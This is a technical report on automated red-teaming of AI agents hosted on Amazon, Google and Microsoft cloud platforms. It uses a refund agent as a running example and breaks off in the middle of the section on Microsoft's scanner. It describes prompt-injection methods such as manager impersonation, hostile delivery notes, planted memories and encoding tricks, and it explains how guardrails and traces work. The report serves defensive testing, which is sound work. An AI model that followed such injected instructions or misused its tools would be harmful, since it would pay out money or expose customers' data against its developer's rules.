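# Automated red-teaming of AI agents hosted on Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms

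## Hosted agents and how automated attacks test them

Automated red-teaming uses software to attack a computer system, with the owner's permission, to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. To test an AI agent, the software sends it hundreds or thousands of hostile messages and records which ones make it do something its developer meant to prevent. Many companies now build their agents on services from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud provider then runs much of the infrastructure under the agent, and a tester may see only part of what happens there.

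### What an agent is and what the provider runs

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose its next step. Microsoft's developer documentation lists three components: the model, which does the reasoning; the instructions, which set the agent's goals and limits; and the tools, which let it fetch data or act on other systems. Software sends the model the instructions, the user's message and a description of each tool. The model returns either text for the user or a request to call a tool with certain inputs. If it requests a tool, the software makes the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This loop repeats until the model produces a final reply or the number of steps reaches a limit.

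A customer-service agent for an online shop might have one tool that looks up orders and another that issues refunds. Its instructions allow refunds of up to $100, only for damaged goods and only to the customer who placed the order. When a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, the model requests a lookup and gets back a record with the price, the date and the buyer's delivery note. It then requests a refund of $40 and tells the customer once the payment system confirms it. Companies already rely on agents for refunds, according to ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026), a report from the yearly conference of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

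The shop could run this loop on its own servers or hand most of the work to a managed service. *What's new in Foundry Agent Service at Ignite 2026* (Jeff, 2026) describes one of Microsoft's options, in which Microsoft runs the loop and the sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), while the developer supplies knowledge, reusable skills and tools. Amazon's equivalent is the "harness" in its AgentCore product. According to AWS's *Overview* of AgentCore, the developer specifies a model, a set of standing instructions and some tools, and the harness handles tool calls, memory and replies, running each session in its own small virtual machine.

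The service identity that the provider supplies, meaning the cloud account or role under which an agent acts, matters a great deal to an attacker because it determines what the agent can reach. A shop, for example, might give its agent a role that can read only single orders or, in haste, one that can read the whole customer database. All three providers now offer identities for individual agents. Google gives every agent a unique cryptographic ID, so that an administrator can trace each action to the agent that took it (Gerstenhaber and Bachman, *Introducing Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, powering the next wave of agents*, 2026). Microsoft can issue an agent its own account in Entra, the company's identity system. According to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026), AWS announced a service on 1 December 2026 that extends the idea to sub-agents, the helpers to which an agent passes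 parts of a task.

The other is memory. In a plain chat, the model loses access to the text when the conversation ends. Managed memory carries some of it forward. Microsoft (2026) distinguishes session memory, which lasts for one conversation, from user memory, which holds facts and preferences across conversations, and from procedural memory, which holds what the agent has learned about how to do its work. The refund agent's user memory might record that a customer complained about a lamp in March. It might also hold a false statement that someone planted in March, which the agent would read again in June.

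Some developers only fill in a configuration and leave the agent's loop to the provider. Others write the loop themselves and use the provider's service to run their code. Here, "hosted agent" covers both cases, because in both the provider manages the agent's execution and identity, and often its memory. Microsoft also sells a product called Hosted Agents, where the term means only agents that a developer writes in code and deploys as containers, which are sealed packages of software. When testing an agent, a developer who wrote the loop can add any logging to it, whereas one who filled in a configuration depends on the records the provider exposes.

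### The three platforms and their names

Test tools and published findings often carry product names that the providers have since dropped.

| Provider | Current platform | Earlier names | What runs the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Amazon Bedrock AgentCore | Successor to Amazon Bedrock Agents, now Agents Classic | AgentCore harness or AgentCore Runtime |
| Google | Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform | Vertex AI | Agent Runtime, formerly Agent Engine |
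| Microsoft | Microsoft Foundry | Azure AI Studio, then Azure AI Foundry | Foundry Agent Service |

Amazon's change is the biggest, because AgentCore is a different product rather than a new name for the old one. AWS launched Bedrock Agents in November 2023 as part of Bedrock, its service for using AI models. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*, the product closed to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing agents keep running with no planned end date, so a weakness in a Classic agent can still affect live systems. But an account with no Bedrock Agents activity in the preceding twelve months gets an error when it tries to create an agent, and AWS grants no exceptions. Researchers can therefore rebuild an experiment on Agents Classic only if they have an account with that recent activity, and only with models that were available by 30 July, when AWS froze the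 list.

Agents Classic and AgentCore also apply defences at different points. A guardrail is a filter, separate from the agent's own instructions, that inspects inputs or outputs and can block them. In Agents Classic, the developer attached guardrails to the agent. In AgentCore, enforcement for the agent as a whole happens at the gateway, which connects the agent to its tools. A guardrail on the underlying model still applies whenever the agent calls that model. A test result from a Classic agent does not carry over to its AgentCore replacement, which needs to be tested separately.

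Google's change was mostly a renaming. On 22 April 2026 it made Vertex AI, its general platform for building with AI, part of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which Gerstenhaber and Bachman call "the evolution of Vertex AI". Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list several dozen renamed features. The most relevant here is Agent Engine, the service that runs agents, which became Agent Runtime. The Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform still had that name in October.

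Microsoft has renamed its platform twice. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, dates Azure AI Studio to November 2023, Azure AI Foundry to November 2024 and Microsoft Foundry to November 2025. Microsoft's community site gives less precise dates and puts the current name in 2026, but Microsoft was already using that name at Ignite, its developer conference, in late 2025. Hosted Agents entered public preview at Ignite, and Microsoft announced its general release on 9 July 2026. *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) still used the names Microsoft Foundry and Foundry Agent Service on 24 November 2026.

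### Prompt injection and tool misuse

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the customer's message and the tool results as one sequence of text. The model is trained to give priority to the developer's instructions, and it usually does. But this priority comes only from training, and prompt injection exploits the lack of a separate mechanism to enforce it.

In direct prompt injection, the user types hostile instructions to override the developer's. A customer of the shop might pose as a manager and claim to have lifted the $100 limit for the day. The agent can check this claim only if someone has built a way to do it. Otherwise, the outcome depends on whether the model follows the customer's message or the developer's rule.

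Indirect prompt injection works through content that the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool result. In the shop, the obvious place for it is the delivery note. A buyer places an order and writes a note telling the agent that the shop has already approved a full refund. The note stays in the database until the agent looks up the order and receives it as part of the tool result. A shop employee who asks the agent to summarise the day's orders might set off the attack without knowing it. Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection "cross-prompt injection" and offers content filters in Foundry to reduce the risk.

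Tool misuse occurs when an agent calls a tool it is allowed to use, but for a purpose or with inputs that its developer did not intend. Examples are refunding $900 on a $40 lamp and looking up a stranger's order. Tool misuse often follows from prompt injection, but either can happen alone. An injection that only makes the agent reveal its instructions involves no tool. And if a customer gives someone else's order number, by mistake or out of curiosity, the agent may look up the order and read out the address without any injection.

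The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A filter that looks for hostile instructions will pass the message with the stranger's order number, because it contains no such instructions, but a check on the tool call can catch it. AgentCore's Policy component intercepts each tool call at the gateway and compares it with the developer's rules before it goes through. A rule against refunds above the purchase price would still apply even if an injection had completely redirected the model, but it would not stop an undeserved refund within that limit, such as $40 for a lamp that arrived in perfect condition.

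### The parts of an automated test

A probe is an automated test that sends hostile input to a system and checks whether the system fails in a defined way. Every probe needs an objective, an attack strategy, a connector, a target and a scorer.

The objective is the failure that the tester is trying to cause. It must be specific enough for a program to check whether it happened, such as "the agent calls the refund tool for an order that the logged-in customer did not place" rather than "the agent misbehaves."

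An attack strategy is a way of rewriting or delivering the hostile request. The tester might encode the request so that a filter fails to recognise it, wrap it in a fictional scene, or spread it over several turns so that no single message looks suspicious. Each objective can be combined with each strategy, so 20 objectives and 10 strategies make 200 attacks. A person would need days to type them in, which is the main reason for automating the work.

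The connector is the code that turns the probe's message into the platform's request format and extracts the reply. Each platform has its own formats and way of authenticating callers. If the connector is faulty, the test may never reach the agent.

The target is the agent under test, including its model, instructions, tools and filters. Testing the model alone reveals little about the refund agent, because the model alone cannot issue refunds. A developer who swaps the model or rewrites the instructions has a new target that has not yet been tested. Testers often change the target deliberately by replacing the real tools with mock tools that return invented data, because a successful attack on the real refund tool would pay out real money. Google sells a version of this in its Agent Simulation feature, which runs agents against synthetic users and virtual tools. When a mock refund tool accepts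 the $900 request, however, the tester does not learn whether the shop's actual payment system would have rejected it.

The scorer determines whether the attack met the objective. For the refund objective, a few lines of code can check whether the order number in the tool call matches one of the customer's own orders. If the failure is in the wording of a reply, testers usually use a judge model, a language model that reads the exchange and decides, sometimes incorrectly, whether the attack succeeded.

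The usual summary of a run is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ attacks attempted

An attack success rate is meaningful only with a stated test for success and a definition of what counts as one attack. Suppose 12 of the 200 attacks on the refund agent succeed, a rate of 6%, and those successes cover 9 of the 20 objectives. A tester who counts an objective as lost when any strategy achieves it will report 45% from the same run, and both figures are correct. Repeating attacks also changes the result, because models usually vary their answers from one try to the next. If each try has an independent 2% chance of working, an attacker who makes 50 tries has a probability of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, of succeeding at least once. The rate also doesn't measure harm, so an attack that makes the agent recite its instructions counts the same as one that makes it pay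 out $900.

### Four levels of access

How much a test can establish depends heavily on what the tester can see and change.

A tester who has only the chat window is in the same position as a customer. The tester can read everything the agent writes, and so can show that it revealed its instructions or a stranger's address. Actions are harder to verify. If the agent writes that it has refunded $900, it may have called the tool or only produced a plausible sentence, and the tester cannot tell which without waiting to see whether the money arrives. The wording of a refusal also may not show whether it came from the model, a guardrail or a rule on tool calls. According to Google Cloud's release notes, developers have been able to replace the reason for a policy denial with a fixed message since 29 September 2026. Indirect injection is possible only where an outsider can write something that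 the agent will read, such as the delivery note.

An authenticated programming interface lets the tester's software call the agent directly. Cloud providers can grant this permission separately from others. In Foundry, for example, an administrator controls separately who may create, invoke and manage agents. The main advantage is that the tester can send thousands of attacks, start each in a clean session, and repeat the same one fifty times to estimate how often it works. The tester generally still sees only the agent's reply. One exception is when a developer has set up AgentCore so that certain tools run in the calling program. The harness then pauses and sends the tool request to that program, so a tester who controls the program sees the request and its inputs.

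A tester with access to both the interface and the trace can check what the agent did as well as what it said. A trace is the platform's record of an agent's steps, including tool calls and their inputs. For the $900 refund, it shows whether the agent called the refund tool with that amount, though it may not show what the payment system did with the request. A trace also reveals failures that the reply hides, such as when an agent apologises and declines after it has already looked up the stranger's order. It helps explain successful attacks too, because the tester can see that the agent changed course right after a particular tool result. All three platforms offer some form of trace, but what they record differs. Agents Classic shows each stage of processing, along with tool calls and database queries. Foundry records model calls and tool calls. In September 2026, Google added a preview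 of tracing for requests through its own agent gateway.

A tester who controls the cloud account has access to everything on the customer's side of the service. The tester can read the agent's instructions, replace real tools with mock ones, plant a hostile delivery note and inspect the agent's memory. Running the 200 attacks with the guardrail on and again with it off gives an estimate of what the guardrail contributes. The tester can also read the permissions of the service identity, which chatting with the agent won't reliably reveal. Suppose the refund agent's lookup tool fetches one order at a time but its role can read every customer record. Even if all 200 attacks failed, that excess permission would remain, and an attack that got past the tool could exploit it.

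A tester who has read the agent's instructions can write attacks that fit them closely, but a stranger in the chat window would have to guess, so more access does not make a test more realistic. A high success rate from inside the account is good evidence that the weaknesses exist, but weaker evidence that an outsider would find them. A low success rate from the chat window is ambiguous, because the agent may be secure or the tester may not have known which tools to target.

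## How a test message reaches an agent on each platform

The tester's software can send the refund agent the same hostile message on Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For example, a customer might pose as a manager and ask for $900 back on a $40 lamp. But the request that carries the message must differ, because each platform has its own address, credentials and way of continuing a conversation. A mistake in any of these can make the agent look safer than it is.

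### Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic

On Agents Classic, the tester sends the message in a single web request, using an operation called InvokeAgent. According to AWS's *InvokeAgent*, the request's address must contain the agent's ID, an alias ID and a session ID. An alias is a label, such as "staging", that points to one version of the agent, so the tester must choose the alias for the version they want to attack. The hostile text goes in a text field in the body of the request.

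The caller signs the request with Amazon credentials that have permission to invoke that alias. The agent acts under a separate service role, which needs its own permissions to use the model, the tools and the data, according to Promptfoo's *AWS Bedrock Agents*, a guide to connecting its tool for testing language-model applications. The agent can therefore pay out $900 if its role permits it, even when the tester's credentials only allow sending messages.

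The session ID determines which earlier messages the agent sees. A multi-turn attack has to keep the same ID throughout, and each unrelated attack needs a new one. If unrelated attacks share an ID, the agent sees the earlier failed attempts, such as messages impersonating a manager, and may be more likely to refuse the next attack.

Memory across sessions uses a different field, the memory ID, which identifies a user. If the developer has turned memory on, AWS writes a summary of each session after it ends and makes it available to later sessions with the same memory ID. The summary takes time to appear, so a test of what carries over must end one session, wait, and open another with the same memory ID. Recall within a single session shows only that the conversation continued.

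The tools usually run on Amazon's side as functions that the developer has deployed. The developer can instead have the agent return control to the calling program, which then handles the tool call. AgentCore's harness can also do this. The tester can then answer the agent's request for a $900 refund with an invented confirmation.

The trace comes back with the reply if the caller enabled it in the request. The caller can't add a guardrail through the request.

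### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AgentCore Runtime runs the developer's code, which sets the format of the conversation. AWS's *InvokeAgentRuntime* specifies the request's headers and address, which identifies the runtime by its ARN (Amazon's unique name for a resource). The body can hold up to 100 MB of data in whatever format the agent expects.

In an example from AWS's *Invoke an AgentCore Runtime agent*, the request body is a JSON object (text in which every value has a label) with one label, "prompt". The shop's developer could instead have chosen "question", added a customer number, and put the answer two levels down in the reply. The tester therefore has to supply a payload template, which is a copy of a working request with a placeholder for the hostile text, and a response path, which gives the location of the answer within the reply.

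A wrong template often produces an error that the tester notices. A wrong response path is more dangerous because the connector might extract an empty string or a status label such as "complete", and a judge model would find nothing harmful in either. Some agents stream their replies in pieces, which the connector has to join before scoring.

The developer can authenticate callers with signed Amazon requests or with OAuth, a standard under which a login service issues temporary access tokens. Amazon's software library can't call an agent that uses OAuth, so the connector has to build the web request itself. A caller can also name the user it is acting for, but this requires an extra permission. A tester may well need that permission for the refund agent, because to test whether one customer can see another's order, the tester has to control which customer the request names.

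The session ID must have at least 33 characters, so a connector that numbers its sessions from 1 will get an error. According to AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, AWS by default shuts down a session's environment after 15 minutes without activity and starts a fresh one when the session resumes. If the agent's code kept the conversation only in that environment, an attack that pauses for longer than that loses its earlier turns. Long-term memory is a separate AgentCore service that the developer's code calls, and the request has no equivalent of Agents Classic's memory ID.

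The developer's code also runs the loop and calls the tools, unless the developer uses the harness. The reply contains whatever the code puts in it, which may be only the final answer. AWS passes trace identifiers in the headers, and a tester with access to the logging system can use them to find the matching records.

The request has no field for a guardrail either. The $900 message reaches the developer's code as the tester wrote it, before the model's guardrail or the gateway's policy can act. If that code calls the refund tool without going through the gateway, the policy does not apply to the call.

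### Google's Agent Runtime

Google's service also runs the developer's code. Google Cloud's quotas for the platform list several kinds of call. A program can send a Query, send a StreamQuery to receive the reply in pieces, or open a live two-way connection. Agents that support A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, also accept a sendMessage request. The quotas' internal names still contain "reasoning engine", an old name for the service.

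Since April 2026, developers have been able to deploy containers they built themselves, so the safest source for the payload is a working call from the shop's application. The caller authenticates with Google Cloud credentials. *Targets*, by the security company Dreadnode, lists Google's application default credentials among the authentication methods that Dreadnode's red-teaming software supports. The software picks up these credentials from the environment it runs in.

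Google stores a session as a series of events, and a message that triggers several tool calls adds several events. Since April, Google Cloud has let callers choose their own session IDs, which makes it easier to match a stored session to the probe that created it. Its Memory Bank can also create memories automatically after a certain number of events or a period of inactivity. If this setting is on, a large test run against a refund agent could leave the agent with false memories, such as memories of managers who don't exist. Memory Bank keeps a permanent version history, so the tester can find out what the run added.

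On 18 June 2026, Google turned on tracing by default for newly deployed agents built with its Agent Development Kit. Agents deployed earlier, or built with another framework, may still need tracing set up manually. Developers have to turn on logging of prompt and reply text separately, and since May those logs have included the user's ID.

Google's content filter, Model Armor, can run at Agent Gateway, the networking component between users, agents and tools, where it inspects the prompts and responses that pass through. A connector that reaches the agent by another route tests it without that filter, so an attacker who must go through the gateway would face a harder target than the test did.

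In June, Google also released a preview of policies that compare each tool call with the user's intent and with business rules written in plain English. The shop could write a rule that a refund must never exceed the purchase price. Developers can try a rule in dry-run mode, in which Google logs the verdict but lets the call go ahead. The tester should record which mode was on, because a $900 refund that succeeds in dry-run mode doesn't show that the rule failed.

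### Microsoft's Foundry Agent Service

Microsoft gives each hosted agent its own address, and a tester will normally use one of two protocols. The Responses protocol follows OpenAI's request format, so any client written for that format can deliver the message. The Invocations protocol accepts whatever JSON the developer's code expects, so the tester needs a payload template and a response path. One agent can support both protocols, but its code may handle them differently, in which case testing one leaves the other untested. The caller presents an Entra token with either protocol.

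Continuing a conversation is the easiest step to get wrong. Microsoft's *Manage hosted agent sessions* distinguishes a session, which is a sandbox with its own files, from a conversation, which is the message history. Under the Responses protocol, reusing the session ID gives the agent the same files but doesn't give the model the earlier messages. To include those messages, the connector has to send a conversation ID or the ID of the previous response.

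In a three-turn attack, the customer might first establish that a manager is speaking, then mention a new refund limit, and finally ask for $900. If the connector reuses only the session ID, the model receives the $900 request without the earlier turns. It refuses, and the tester wrongly records that the agent withstood the full attack. Under the Invocations protocol, the developer's code keeps the history, and the connector must put the session ID in the URL. If the connector puts it in the request body instead, Foundry passes it to the agent's code and may route the message to a different sandbox.

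Foundry also attaches an isolation key to each session to limit which sessions a caller can see. By default, Microsoft derives the key from the caller's Entra token, so all messages from a single test account share a scope. To test whether one customer can reach another's session, the tester needs two accounts, or an agent that reads the key from a request header. Microsoft does not validate the key in that header and warns that the key is no substitute for access control. The tester might therefore check whether the shop's application lets a customer change the key.

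The developer's code calls the tools, often through a Toolbox, a single connection point that Foundry manages. According to Brady, Toolboxes became generally available in the summer of 2026 and keep the tools' credentials outside the agent's code. An injection that makes the agent print its own settings should therefore not reveal the password to the payment system, although the agent can still use that system.

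The developer has to connect the project to Application Insights, Microsoft's monitoring service, to collect traces. A tester also needs permission there to read them. Microsoft says Foundry's traces can include the inputs and results of tool calls, but they may take a few minutes to appear, so the connector can't read them from the reply. In April 2026, Microsoft still classed tracing for hosted agents as a preview, while tracing for prompt agents, which developers build by configuration alone, was generally available.

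Microsoft's guardrails are the most complicated of the group. They can inspect the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool checks were in preview and run only if the developer selects them. An agent's guardrail completely replaces the one on its model. In Microsoft's example, a model has a filter for violent content, but its agent has a different setting for users' messages and none for tools. The agent's setting applies to the messages, and nothing scans the tool calls. In the shop's case, a hostile delivery note arrives as a tool response, so a filter that covers only user input would miss it.

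Microsoft's documentation is unclear about which rule applies to agents with no guardrail of their own. The overview says that the agent inherits its model's guardrail, but *Add a content safety guardrail to a hosted agent* says that a hosted agent runs without a content safety guardrail unless the developer sets one. Both can be true if the first statement applies only to prompt agents, but the overview doesn't make that distinction. The guide to hosted agents also describes screening only for prompts and replies and doesn't mention tool results.

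A tester can read the agent's definition to see whether it has a guardrail, then send one message that the policy should block to see whether the guardrail works. If the guardrail works, Foundry rejects the message before the agent's code runs and returns an error labelled "content_filter".

Some settings are also easy to misread. Spotlighting, a preview feature that helps a model tell untrusted text from instructions, has no effect on agents even if their guardrail includes it. In its table of severity levels, Microsoft says "Low" flags everything from low severity upwards but also calls it the least restrictive level, which is a contradiction. A tester should record what a threshold blocks as well as its name.

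On every platform, the tester needs to control which version of the agent receives the messages. Google and Microsoft let developers split traffic between versions, so a test run can reach two versions and produce an average that describes neither. Microsoft's Foundry lets the caller fix the version when creating a session. On Amazon's services, the alias or endpoint determines the version.

| | Agents Classic | AgentCore Runtime | Google Agent Runtime | Foundry hosted agents |
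|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request format | Amazon's own | The developer's own | Query or StreamQuery, with the inputs the agent expects | OpenAI's format (Responses) or the developer's own (Invocations) |
| Credentials | Signed AWS request | Signed AWS request or OAuth token | Google Cloud credentials | Entra token |
| What continues a conversation | Session ID | Session ID, if the agent's code keeps the history | Session ID, if the agent uses Google's sessions | Conversation or previous response ID (Responses); the developer's code (Invocations) |
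| Long-term memory | Memory ID in the request | Separate AgentCore service | Memory Bank | Foundry memory (a preview in June 2026) |
| Who runs the tools | AWS, or the caller if the agent returns control | The developer's code | The developer's code | The developer's code, often through a Toolbox |
| Where the trace appears | In the reply, if the caller asks for it | In separate logs | In Google's observability tools | In Application Insights |
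| Where guardrails sit | On the agent | On the model and at the gateway | At Agent Gateway | Around the agent, on prompts and replies |

### What a connector can and cannot do

Ready-made connectors save the tester from writing most of this code, but each covers only some cases. Promptfoo's Bedrock connector works with existing Agents Classic deployments but does not call AgentCore. For compatibility with older configuration files, it accepts guardrail and tool settings, but it leaves them out of the request without showing an error.

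This could easily spoil an experiment. If a tester runs the 200 attacks twice, once with a guardrail in Promptfoo's configuration and once without it, both runs go to the same agent with the same defences. The results come out about equal, and the tester concludes that the guardrail is useless, although it never ran. Promptfoo advises checking the trace, because "configuration alone is not evidence that a guardrail ran." To compare the two properly, the tester has to change the deployed agent.

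Adding a refund tool to Promptfoo's configuration doesn't give the agent one, because InvokeAgent calls an agent that already exists. Another Amazon operation, described in AWS's *InvokeInlineAgent*, accepts tools as part of the request, but that would test a different agent, and the results wouldn't show how the shop's deployed agent behaves. Promptfoo also doesn't run tools automatically when an agent returns control, so unless the tester writes additional code, the test stops when the agent asks for the refund.

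Promptfoo starts a new session for each call by default, which suits unrelated attacks. For a conversation, the tester has to set one session ID, send the messages one at a time and turn off caching, which stores an answer and reuses it when the same question comes up again. Caching also matters for repeated attacks, because fifty tries of the same message may return fifty copies of one answer, which would make the estimated success rate either 0% or 100%.

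With the trace switched on, Promptfoo can check whether the agent called a particular tool. Its documentation shows a test that passes when a calculator appears in the trace and fails when the trace is missing. A security test usually checks that the agent did *not* call a tool, such as one that issues refunds. A missing trace then looks the same as a trace without that call, so the test should first confirm that a trace exists.

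The red-teaming company SPLX offers a connector for AgentCore that takes the runtime's ARN, its region, Amazon access keys, a payload template and a response path. The template has placeholders for the attack message and the session ID. SPLX's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* recommends making one call from the shop's own application, copying the request body, and replacing the customer's message with the attack placeholder. The tester finds the response path by inspecting a real reply.

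SPLX's form can extract text, images, audio and documents from the reply, but it has no setting for fetching a trace, so it can't confirm a tool call unless the developer's code includes tool calls in its replies. The form has no field for an OAuth token either, so it doesn't suit an AgentCore agent that requires one.

Dreadnode's *Azure AI Foundry* describes how to test a model deployment rather than a Foundry agent. The tester supplies an Azure key and the deployment's name, and Dreadnode sends prompts to the model in OpenAI's chat format. In the guide's example, the software hides a request for lock-picking instructions in an image, and a judge model scores the answer.

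Such a test covers only the refund agent's model. Even the filter may be different, because an agent's guardrail replaces the model's.

Dreadnode's software can also send messages to systems other than models through its general connector for web services. The connector accepts a request template and a response path, and can authenticate with a bearer token or with Azure or Google credentials. A tester could point the connector at a Foundry agent's address, but would have to build the request and handle the sessions.

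The same guide instructs the judge model to give a zero to refusals, vague answers and requests for more input, such as "please provide the audio". This scoring makes sense for measuring whether the model gave harmful help. But a model asks for missing audio when the connector has failed to attach it, so that zero reflects a broken test.

### Quotas and requests that never arrive

Automated tests send many messages quickly, and cloud providers limit how many they will accept. Above the limit, the provider throttles the caller by rejecting requests, usually with error code 429, until the rate falls. The tester learns nothing about the agent from a throttled attack. If the connector passes the error message to a judge model, the judge will find no harmful content and may score it as a refusal.

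Suppose the provider throttles 80 of the 200 attacks on the refund agent, and 7 of the remaining 120 succeed. The attack success rate is 3.5% if the throttled attacks are counted as refusals and 5.8% if they are left out. The second figure is better but can still mislead, because throttling isn't random. Multi-turn attacks send more messages, so they are more likely to have one throttled, and they may also be the attacks most likely to succeed. The best course is to resend each throttled attack until it gets through, restarting multi-turn attacks from the first turn.

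The limits vary widely. AgentCore by default accepts 1,000 requests and 25 new sessions a second for each account, so its own quotas would rarely slow down a test of this size. Google's default is 90 queries a minute for each project in each region, but the real limit can be lower because Google Cloud also caps the events that a project can add to its sessions at 300 a minute. Google's worked example uses 12 events per query for an agent that makes several tool calls. At that rate, the agent can handle 25 queries a minute, so the 200 attacks would take 8 minutes, and running each one 50 times would take 6 hours and 40 minutes.

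Google's quotas apply to all requests in a project, including those from the shop's real customers. A test in the live project can use up the quota and lock those customers out, which is a strong reason to test a copy of the agent in a separate project.

In Foundry, each model deployment has caps on requests and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per minute. Microsoft says the Agent Service adds no rate limit of its own. One message to the refund agent can trigger three or four calls to the model as the agent looks up the order, processes the result and requests a refund. A tester who counts only messages will therefore underestimate how close the agent is to the cap on requests.

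A tester can also run out of sessions. Before hosted agents became generally available in July 2026, Microsoft allowed 50 active sessions at a time for each subscription and region, though customers could request more. A session stayed active for 15 minutes after its last message, so a tester who opened a new session for each of the 200 attacks could reach the limit within the first minute. Deleting each session as soon as its attack ended would make room for another.

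Bedrock agents can write and run programs through a feature called code interpreter. Amazon limits how many code interpreter sessions can be open at once in each account and region, and the limit can be as low as 25. SPLX's *Amazon Bedrock Agents* warns that a fast scan can reach this limit quickly and that the failure may appear as an internal server error. A connector that checks only for code 429 would treat these failures as faults in the agent. SPLX advises sending 20 messages a minute or fewer, and turning off parallel requests or keeping their number low.

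Status codes don't reliably show what happened to a test message. Code 400 can mean an exceeded quota on Agents Classic, but on Foundry it can mean that a guardrail blocked the message. AgentCore reports an exceeded quota with code 402. A guardrail block counts as a failed attack, while an exceeded quota is an error and should be left out of the count. Agents Classic can also report an error inside a reply whose status code indicates success, so the connector has to read the contents as well as the code.

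Most connectors need a rule for retrying failed requests. AWS and Microsoft both recommend exponential backoff, which means waiting longer after each failure, and Microsoft suggests adding a random delay so that requests don't all return at once. Amazon's software library already retries up to five times when a Classic agent's model isn't ready. Messages that remain undelivered after the retries should be counted separately in the results. Promptfoo supports this by listing provider errors separately from failed checks.

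### What the providers permit

The shop owns its agent, but the agent runs on a cloud provider's computers and uses a model that may belong to a third company. As of 2025, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all let customers carry out penetration tests (authorised attacks to find weaknesses) on their own cloud resources without asking first, though Amazon limited this to a list of services. This permission mainly covers infrastructure. Hostile prompts also fall under the acceptable-use terms for the AI service, and sometimes under those of the company that made the model. A test that asks for $900 is unlikely to break those terms, but a generic attack list that includes requests for weapons or malware could, even if the agent refuses every one.

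The terms that apply to a test message can depend on which model the agent uses. On 2 June 2026, Google Cloud updated its documents on abuse monitoring and data retention to match a new Advanced AI Safety Addendum. The update covers terms specific to partner companies and the logging of requests and responses for models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Opus. Changing the model can therefore change who keeps a record of the attacks, which matters if they contain real customer data.

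Automated monitoring may flag a test as a real attack. Microsoft lists abuse detection among the protections on its model endpoints, and its Defender for Cloud product detects jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules. Google's security dashboard ranks the ten agents with the most content violations, and a refund agent under test could top that list in an afternoon. The shop's security staff should know about the test beforehand, or they may spend the day investigating it.

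Microsoft also requires customers to get its approval before they can turn off the content filters on the models it sells directly. A tester therefore has to apply before running one of the most informative experiments, comparing the refund agent with and without the filters.

Marking the traffic helps the shop tell a test from a real attack. *Targets*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that the company adds a special header to every request from its red-teaming product so that customers can find the test messages in their logs. However, the header gives the cloud provider no reason to ignore the test messages. A tester planning thousands of plainly harmful requests should get the provider's written agreement before sending any.

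## Microsoft's scanner for Foundry agents

Foundry includes an automated attack tool that Microsoft calls the AI Red Teaming Agent. This report calls it "the scanner" to avoid confusing it with the agents it attacks. A shop that runs its refund agent on Foundry can use the scanner without writing a connector, because the scanner finds the agent by name. However, the shop depends on Microsoft's choice of attacks and can test only the types of agents and tools that the scanner supports.

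### From harmful text to harmful actions

Microsoft released the scanner as a public preview on 4 April 2025. At launch, it tested whether a model or application would produce text that was hateful, sexual, violent or about self-harm. According to Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025), a language model that Microsoft fine-tuned for the purpose helps to simulate a hostile user. Microsoft's safety evaluators score each reply, and a report breaks down the results by type of harm and attack difficulty. Customers pay for the scoring.

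The refund agent could pass all of these tests and still pay out $900 for a $40 lamp, because a polite refund confirmation contains nothing hateful or violent.

The attack strategies come from PyRIT (the Python Risk Identification Tool), an open-source toolkit from Microsoft's AI red team. The scanner starts with a plain hostile request, and PyRIT rewrites it. In Microsoft's example, a model refuses to explain how to loot a bank but may answer when the question's characters are reversed. Such disguises can work on the model as well as on filters, because models learn to refuse mostly from ordinary text. Testers can also combine strategies, for example by encoding a request in Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and then shifting each letter 13 places along the alphabet.

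By December 2025, Microsoft listed 24 strategies. Eighteen of them change only how the characters look or how the text is encoded. Of the other six, one adds a hostile suffix, one puts the request in the past tense, one uses a ready-made jailbreak prompt, one hides the attack in a tool result, and two spread it over several turns. One of those two, Crescendo, goes a little further with each message.

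Strategies that disguise the characters in a prompt are probably the least useful against the refund agent. A request for $900 contains no words that would trigger a filter for violence or hate, so disguising its text would gain an attacker little. A customer who poses as a manager over several turns is a more plausible threat.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says PyRIT is strong in automated testing, multi-turn attacks, scoring and logging. It found gaps in how PyRIT tracks an agent's state, simulates attacks on the coordination between an agent's parts, and analyses behaviour over long periods. Some of these gaps exist because PyRIT was originally built to test chat models, which have no tools or stored state to track.

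On 25 November 2025, Microsoft added three tests specifically for agents, which cover prohibited actions, leaks of sensitive data and failure to stick to the task. It also added indirect prompt injection as an attack strategy. The new tests examine an agent's tool calls as well as its words. They run only in Microsoft's cloud, in what Microsoft calls a "minimally sandboxed environment". Testers can also run the harmful-content tests on their own computers.

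The scanner was still a preview in June 2026, so it came without a service guarantee, and Microsoft advised against using it for production workloads. Microsoft's separate documentation for the older Foundry portal then covered only the original four types of harmful text, so a tester who reads it could easily conclude that the agent tests don't exist.

### A cloud run, step by step

To start a run, the tester needs a Foundry project, the "Foundry User" role on it and a deployed agent. The portal has a wizard for people who don't write code. Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud* explains how to do the same thing in Python.

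The tester first chooses which version of the agent to attack, and Microsoft's sample code for this step is easy to misuse. The code in the cloud guide refers to a version without first defining it. The sample in the November launch post, Microsoft (2025), creates a new version of the agent, instructed to be a helpful assistant that answers general questions. Microsoft marks this step as optional, but a tester who copied it and filled in the refund agent's name would scan a version that had neither the shop's refund rules nor its tools.

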